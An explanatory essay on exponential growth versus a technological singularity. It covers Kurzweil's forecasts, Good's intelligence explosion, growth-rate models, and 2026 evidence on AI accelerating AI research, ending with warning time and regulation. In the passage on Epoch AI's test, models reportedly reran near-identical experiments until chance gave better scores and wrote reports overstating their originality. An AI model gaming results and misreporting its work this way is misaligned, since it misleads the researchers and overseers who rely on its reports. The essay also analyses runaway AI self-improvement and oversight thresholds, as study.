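Whether 42 percent is a good score depends on how hard the forecasts were. Armstrong and colleagues call it impressive because many of the forecasts were quite specific, though they warn that hindsight makes difficulty hard to judge. They also had no other forecaster to compare with Kurzweil. The best test would have been to ask other people in 1999 which statements on his list they expected to come true. If informed readers had picked the same successes, his theory would have contributed little to his record.

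Kurzweil's most famous successful forecast appeared in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), which predicted that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and information services. Rennie points to a partial precedent in France, where by 1987 people were already using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up telephone numbers and chat with strangers. Kurzweil was right that such services would spread around the world, but others had imagined them too.

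The programmer Dan Luu made a wider comparison in *futurist predictions*. Luu graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's forecasts and found 7 percent accurate, compared with 3 percent for the physicist Michio Kaku, 10 percent for the futurist Patrick Dixon, 50 percent for the software engineer Steve Yegge, and 100 percent for the economist Bryan Caplan. But the forecasts were not equally difficult. Caplan mostly bet against other people's unlikely claims, and such bets are usually easy to win but teach little about new technology. Luu also chose the more successful forecasters from memory because they had good records, so their scores don't show how a typical expert would have done.

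Kurzweil rarely attached probabilities to his forecasts, so another standard test, calibration, can't be applied to most of them. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70 percent chance, about 70 of them should happen. Without such numbers, a failed bold guess counts the same as a failed confident prediction.

The number of forecasts also exaggerates the amount of evidence, because many depend on the same development. When virtual reality failed to become lifelike, it took several of the 2019 statements down with it. If every pair of n forecasts has a correlation of r, their average is only as informative as that of

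n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

independent forecasts. Nobody has measured r for Kurzweil's list, but even a low value of 0.1 would make the 105 statements for 2019 worth about nine independent ones, and the 172 for 2009 worth about the same. Two scores from samples that small would typically differ by about 21 percentage points through luck alone. The actual drop, from 43 percent to 24, is 19 points. If the forecasts were fully independent, luck would typically account for only about 6 points. The lower score for 2019 may therefore mean that Kurzweil gets worse at longer range, or only that he was wrong about a few technologies that appear many times on the list.

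All of these forecasts come from Kurzweil, and their success depends on his judgement as well as on exponential growth. Someone could accept the same trends in computing without predicting that people would dictate their letters. Armstrong and colleagues therefore give more weight to Kurzweil's model of steady progress in computing than to his personal predictions. They also conclude from his self-assessment that he does not make good use of feedback. Luu agrees, noting that Kurzweil kept using the same method in book after book although most of the earlier forecasts that Luu could check had failed.

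## How steady exponential growth differs from a singularity

Kurzweil's forecast of a Singularity in 2045 will be harder to judge than a forecast about telephones or eyeglasses, because writers use the word to mean very fast growth, a point beyond which prediction fails, or a runaway process in which machines design better machines. Steady exponential growth can make change very fast without ever causing a runaway process or making prediction fail.

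### Nine meanings and three schools

Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature.

| Meaning | What happens |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of new technology |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligent systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
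| Superintelligence | Something more intelligent than people comes into existence |
| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict |
| Phase transition | Society shifts to a new form of organization |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings gains and instability, then a crisis |
| Inflexion point | Growth along an S-curve stops speeding up and starts to slow |
| Infinite progress | Some rate of progress becomes infinite at a definite date |

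Sandberg notes that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. He sees three main groups in the list: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had described the same three in a 2007 essay for MIRI. He called them schools and gave each a "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim".

Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological advances speed up later advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its stronger claim is that this change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely.

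The prediction horizon comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. His *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) defined the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". It would be caused by an intelligence greater than ours, which might arise from AI, large computer networks, links between people and computers, or biology. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong claim with chess, where predicting the exact moves of a program like Deep Blue would require playing as well as Deep Blue.

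Vinge distinguished between a mind that is merely faster than ours and one that is better. A dog's mind running at enormous speed might live through a thousand years of dog life without having a single human insight. He thought the world after the Singularity would depend on minds as different from ours as ours are from a dog's, so he expected human models to fail there.

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it told people how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not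 that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

Good's date was wrong, and his argument has a gap. He wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he didn't show that the feedback would be strong enough to cause runaway growth. Each machine could improve on its designer by less than the last one did, and intelligence could level off.

### Where the schools contradict each other

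Yudkowsky points out that the three schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who predicts 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both other schools. Vinge holds that nobody can foresee what such minds will do, and Good's argument implies that the curve should steepen, because human brains produced the historical trend and much faster minds would produce the rest.

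Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. A trend fitted to the work of human engineers is reasonable evidence about the years before 2029, but much weaker evidence about the years from 2029 to 2045, when, by his own account, machines will do a growing share of the engineering.

Kurzweil answered Vinge in the 2001 essay. He had once found it difficult to see past the arrival of superhuman intelligence, but after twenty years of thought he believed that people can think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about what follows. This is plausible for totals such as the amount of computing in 2045, which a forecaster might estimate without knowing how it will be used. But Kurzweil also predicted that superhuman intelligences would seem to unenhanced people like "their transcendent servants", and no price-performance curve supports that claim about what those minds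 will want.

Vinge also based his forecast largely on a trend, the steady improvement of computer hardware, and wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He used the trend only to estimate when the singularity would arrive, which is consistent with his view that the world after it can't be predicted.

Any of the three processes could also occur without the others. Technology could keep growing exponentially under human direction and never produce a superhuman mind. Prediction can fail without growth, as in a model Sandberg reviews in which prices swing chaotically and small errors about today's market soon ruin a forecast. Machines could also overtake people without any acceleration. If machine intelligence rose by the same amount every year from a very low start, few people would notice for decades. It would then cross the narrow range between the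 least and most capable humans in a short time, and observers would experience this as a sudden event.

### What makes 2045 a date

An exponential curve has no nearly vertical phase. It looks steep wherever the chart ends, so its shape gives no reason to single out 2045 or any other year. In 2001 Kurzweil described the Singularity as the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth, though he conceded that mathematically there is no rupture and that "the growth rates remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large".

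Kurzweil set the Singularity at 2045 because that is roughly when he expected a year's new computers to have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. A billion is a round number, and nothing in particular is known to happen at that level. If price-performance doubles every 18 months, each factor of ten in the threshold moves the date by five years. A threshold of a million would have put the date around 2030, and a trillion would have put it around 2060.

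A steady increase can cause an abrupt change at a threshold, as when heated water reaches its boiling point, but Kurzweil would need evidence that society changes abruptly at a billionfold increase and not at a millionfold one.

He also treated the break as relative to the observer. In the essay, he wrote that progress looks like a rupture only "from our currently limited perspective", and that people who merge with machines will become intelligent enough to follow it. If so, those people would notice no singularity, while people who remain unenhanced would lose track of progress at different times.

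Another passage in the same essay is much closer to Good's explosion. Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists who are a thousand times more intelligent than today's and think a thousand times faster. They make themselves a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, at which point an hour brings a century of progress.

Whether this scenario stays exponential depends on how much thinking each improvement takes. Suppose doubling the scientists' speed always takes them one year of their own thinking time. The first doubling then takes a calendar year, the next six months, the next three months, and infinitely many doublings fit into two years. For growth to remain exponential, each doubling must take exactly twice as much thinking as the one before, so that every doubling takes the same calendar time. Kurzweil gives no reason to expect the required thinking to increase at exactly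 this rate.

### The exponent that separates the cases

The growth rule that Sandberg discusses expresses the balance as a single number:

dX/dt = g · X^φ

For a quantity that starts at 1, dividing both sides by X^φ and adding up the changes from time 0 to time t gives

X = [1 + (1 − φ) · g · t]^(1/(1 − φ))

when φ is not 1, and X = e^(gt) when it is. The table uses a g of 2 percent a year, so all three quantities start at the same size and the same speed.

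| Years | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 75 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 90 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 99 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 7.4 | infinite |

When φ is above 1, the expression in square brackets shrinks to zero, and X becomes infinite, at

t = 1 / [(φ − 1) · g]

An exponent φ slightly above 1 makes little difference for a long time. With φ at 0.9, 1 and 1.1, the quantity grows to 6.2, 7.4 and 9.3 times its starting value after a century, and the curve with φ = 1.1 does not become infinite until year 500. A century of data could easily be too little to distinguish the three curves. The starting growth rate g matters as much as the exponent. If g were 100 percent a year instead of 2 percent, the curve with φ = 1.5 would reach infinity after two years.

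Kurzweil's own model crosses the line at φ = 1 if spending on computation responds to knowledge of how to build computers, W, instead of growing on a fixed schedule. If spending is proportional to W^ε, the model becomes

dW/dt = g · W^(1 + ε)

The exponent is now above 1 for any positive ε (epsilon). With ε = 0.5, doubling knowledge raises spending by 41 percent, and W follows the last column of the table. Even with ε = 0.1, where doubling knowledge raises spending by only 7 percent, W eventually becomes infinite.

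This version assumes that ideas never get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues' model of research adds that difficulty through the number β. Combining the two effects gives

φ = 1 − β + ε

Growth is slower than exponential if difficulty rises faster than effort (β > ε), exponential if they balance, and hyperbolic if effort rises faster. In the chip industry, research effort grew by about 7 percent a year while transistor counts grew by 35 percent, so ε is about 0.2. Bloom and colleagues' β for chips is also 0.2. They estimated β from that same steady growth, so the match is not a separate discovery, but it does explain why Moore's law stayed straight on a logarithmic plot. Companies raised their research budgets just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty.

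Good's intelligence explosion amounts to a sudden rise in ε. Better technology does not itself add human researchers, so progress affects research effort only through budgets. If AI systems do the research, better AI increases that effort directly, without anyone having to recruit or train people.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, modeled a version of this in 1985. He assumed that people spend money on artificial computer scientists, and that computing power per dollar doubles faster as the combined community of people and machines grows. Sandberg's calculations start when machines reach roughly human ability and computing power per dollar doubles every four years. If the first year's spending buys enough machines to double the community, the model reaches infinity in less than five years. With only a hundredth of that spending, it still does so in about 21 years.

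### What an infinity in a model means

The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen used the growth rule to argue that φ must be exactly 1, which means that knowledge grows exponentially. If φ is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at some future date, which they consider impossible. If φ is below 1, knowledge must have been zero at some date in the past. In the example above, the curve with φ = 0.5 starts from zero a hundred years before year 0.

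Sandberg rejects the argument because it requires one formula to hold for all time. A hyperbola can describe several centuries of growth accurately and then fail, as the curve that predicted an infinite population in November 2026 did. Its failure does not mean that population growth had never accelerated.

Einstein's equations give an infinite density at the centre of a black hole, and physicists take this as a sign that another theory is needed there. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who fitted population and economic data with curves that become infinite at a finite date, wrote that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Something left out of the formula must therefore become important by roughly the date at which the formula becomes infinite.

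Hyperbolic growth must change before it reaches the infinity in its formula, but the formula can't be used to predict what will happen instead. In a model of cities by Luis Bettencourt and colleagues, larger cities produce more wealth per person, which makes growth hyperbolic as long as resources last. When resources run short, the city collapses unless a major innovation raises the limit. Each new cycle starts from a larger city and reaches its limit sooner, so the innovations have to come at ever shorter intervals. Hyperbolic growth could therefore end in a collapse, a levelling off or a new period of growth.

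### Growth in jumps

Growth can change regime by jumping from one steady exponential rate to another, rather than by following a hyperbola. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) compared a hyperbola with three modes of steady growth separated by jumps. The hyperbola missed the estimates of world output by 10 percent on average and became infinite in 2004, while the three modes together missed by less than 2 percent.

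| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144-fold |

The first row measures the size of the largest brains instead of output, so it is only loosely comparable with the others. Hanson suggests that fast-growing activities normally slow down when they reach the limits of the surrounding economy. Very rarely, one of them reorganizes the whole economy, which then grows at that activity's rate. Farming competed with hunting for land and labour and replaced it quickly. Industry and farming helped each other, so the transition to industry has been slow.

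If another jump resembled the earlier ones, the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later blog post, Hanson predicted that within about a century the economy would shift, over five years, to doubling every month or faster. His model is of very little use for predicting the date. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings as the farming or hunting mode, the shift would have come in 1976 or 1996, both of which had passed when he revised the paper in 2000.

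The industrial doubling time of six years is also doubtful. Hanson's model predicts that the economy will approach this rate, but nobody has observed it, and world output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote. He estimated that the new mode would become dominant around 2020. However, the doubling times listed in *Hyperbolic growth*, an essay on the same data, fell to 15 years by 1975 and then lengthened to 20 years and more. This slowdown is evidence against both a continuing hyperbola and Hanson's claim that growth is still accelerating toward a six-year doubling time.

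An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year and soon reach physical limits. Its growth would still be exponential, because the growth rate would be constant and output would not become infinite in a finite time. Hanson's theory therefore allows a sudden jump in the growth rate without a mathematical singularity. It differs from Kurzweil's law because the jump interrupts the trend, and past growth rates don't predict the new one.

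### Altman's smooth curve

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a milder account in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025). He wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", but that life had so far changed much less than one might expect. Robots were not walking the streets, and people still died of disease. He described progress as one smooth curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

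This description is accurate for an exponential, but it does not support the announcement. A curve that looks the same from every point cannot show that a takeoff had just begun in June 2025. The phrase "event horizon" also fits poorly in an essay that predicts what AI and robots will do in each of the next few years, since Vinge used the idea for a future that nobody can foresee.

Altman did give one reason to expect more than steady growth. He wrote that AI was already making AI researchers more productive, and called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) reported that people argued heatedly about the claim on social media. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 Altman was saying he had begun, for the first time in more than a decade, to think about what comes after superintelligence.

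Altman's smooth curve and Good's intelligence explosion differ in how AI affects the pace of research. If AI makes researchers more productive by a constant factor, progress jumps to a faster rate and stays there. An explosion requires that factor to keep growing as AI improves.

### How much of AI research AI now does

AI systems now do much of the engineering in AI laboratories. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that most of the people he met at leading laboratories wrote code entirely through AI systems and increasingly used them to test and check it. He concluded that AI had automated a major part of AI research and was speeding up everyone who works on it.

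More code doesn't necessarily mean faster research. Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, considers the case in which work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If researchers spend half their time on such work and AI doesn't speed it up, even instantaneous coding can only double their output.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment on actual research speed. METR randomly assigned participants one of two AI models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Anthropic released the two models about four months apart, so this is a large gain for one generation. But it applies to a single task whose result can be measured by timing the script.

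Models do much worse when they have to produce a new idea by themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) summarize a test by Epoch AI in which models tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the human method, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access.

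GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying older techniques. Its version also slowed training, and adjusting for time reduced the figure to 15 percent. Claude Fable 5 found no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their reports made the results look more original than they were. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the human paper in training, scored higher but did not match the human method.

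The report *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies from 2026 in which agents worked on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Their conclusion is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, because AI can speed up researchers considerably before it can replace them. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility.

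### Whether the speed-up can feed itself

Speeding up researchers speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, for several reasons whose effects Cotra (2026) tries to estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on the computing used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, the pace of algorithmic progress must more than double to double the overall pace. If computing and algorithms had contributed equally, for example, it must triple. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

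Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that experiments and labour are equally important, so that progress is proportional to the square root of labour when computing power is fixed. Making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast then requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten times as much labour.

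Anthropic's staff say they get about 12 times as much done with internal models. METR judged an earlier staff survey to be poor evidence, partly because people find it hard to estimate how much AI speeds them up, so the staff's estimate is weaker support than it looks.

Cotra's square root is an assumption about how easily labour can replace experiments. Ho and Whitfill ask how much faster AI would progress with a million AIs that each surpass the best human researchers. If these AIs increase research labour ten-thousandfold while the computing power for experiments stays fixed, algorithmic progress becomes 100 times faster with an elasticity of substitution of 1, which is Cotra's case. It becomes about 2,500 times faster with an elasticity of 2, but only twice as fast with an elasticity of 0.5, because researchers then spend nearly all their time waiting for results.

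METR's central estimate seems to rule out the strictest bottleneck, since doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithms to improve more than twice as fast. The low end of METR's range doesn't rule it out, because an overall speed-up of 1.3 times requires algorithms to improve only 1.6 times as fast if computing and algorithms contribute equally. METR reported no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis.

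Whether the process can run away again depends on φ. With a fixed stock of chips, better algorithms let a company run more or better AI researchers, so labour grows with A, the efficiency of algorithms. Under Cotra's assumption, research effort then grows as the square root of A, which makes ε equal to 0.5. Growth explodes if β is below 0.5 and slows if β is above it. Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 0.2 for chips but above 3 for the whole economy, so their figures don't show whether β for AI is above or below 0.5. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on weaker data than most people realize, and that experiments would help most.

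If algorithms alone could not sustain an explosion, improvements in hardware might. The research group Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip designs and chip production. The software loop is the fastest, because each cycle takes only as long as training the next model. The production loop requires new factories, which take years to build. An explosion that needed all three loops would therefore give governments and rival companies much more time to react.

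Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The evidence for compounding is still thin. Progress that has doubled its speed once could be starting a hyperbola or following a faster but steady exponential. Mowshowitz notes that, based on public models alone, one could still argue that the pace changed only in a single jump, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos in April. Anthropic's unreleased models make a sustained acceleration more likely.

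A sum of steady exponentials can look like acceleration for a while. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay from earlier in 2026, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. If one company starts with 90% of the revenue and grows at a steady 3.5-fold a year while the other grows at a steady tenfold, total growth rises from 4.2-fold in the first year to 8.2-fold in the fourth, then levels off near tenfold.

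The length of tasks that AI can finish offers another test. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, noted that annual growth had risen from about threefold before 2024 to tenfold. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. The tenfold rate had continued up to November. If it holds through 2027, that would suggest a new steady rate, while a further rise as AI does more of the research would make the case for an explosion much stronger.

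For now, the evidence from 2026 counts against a single unchanging exponential and supports the feedback that Good described, but it doesn't show that the feedback is strong enough to make φ greater than 1.

### Warning time

The views differ most in how much warning they would give. Under the growth rule with φ above 1, the time left before the formula becomes infinite depends only on the exponent and the current doubling time, T:

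time left = T / [0.69 · (φ − 1)]

| φ | Time left, in current doubling times | If the doubling time is 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | no limit |
| 1.1 | 14.4 | 4.3 years |
| 1.5 | 2.9 | 10 months |
| 2 | 1.4 | 5 months |

The last column uses the recent doubling time of AI's task length as an illustration, because nobody knows whether it is the right quantity to put in the formula. The table shows why two people who accept the same current growth rate can disagree about whether the world has months or decades.

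Each view also makes a prediction that would set it apart from the others.

| View | Distinctive prediction | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | The doubling time stays the same even when AI does most research | Forecasters can estimate dates years ahead |
| Jump between modes | Growth speeds up greatly within a few years, then holds steady | A small sector grows at the new rate beforehand |
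| Intelligence explosion | Doubling times keep shrinking as AI does more research | Progress inside AI laboratories speeds up first |
| Limit to prediction | Forecasts that worked before superhuman AI fail after it | Little or none about what follows |

Vinge also wrote that in a world without a singularity, engineers would fail to automate increasingly complex hardware design, and hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s. Clock speeds stalled then, but transistor counts kept rising, and AI has since taken over much of software design.

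If progress stays exponential, governments can tie rules to a level of ability, review them every few years and correct mistakes. A regulator that notices a danger at 1 percent of the critical level has 6.6 doublings left, or about 13 years if ability doubles every two years and about two years if it doubles every 3.6 months. Under Hanson's theory, small parts of the economy that grow far faster than the rest are worth watching. A sector that makes up 0.1 percent of output takes about ten years to match the size of today's economy if it doubles every year, or about ten months if it doubles every month.

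An intelligence explosion would require rules based on the rate of progress, in place before it began. Anthropic's safety policy already includes a threshold based on that rate. The company reaches it when capabilities advance at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks the company already has.

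Outsiders can't use such a threshold without seeing the evidence. The earliest signs of an explosion would appear in unreleased models and internal research records, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative about them. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. Disclosure rules would be useful under steady growth too, because regulators could see from a company's internal models what the public will be using some months later.

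Vinge doubted that governments could prevent the Singularity, because automation offers such large advantages that a country banning it would only ensure that someone else developed it first. But he compared the Singularity to an avalanche, and thought people could influence it by choosing how it starts. If people can't predict what will happen once superhuman AI exists, safeguards they plan to add afterwards may come too late, so the most important ones have to work from the beginning.
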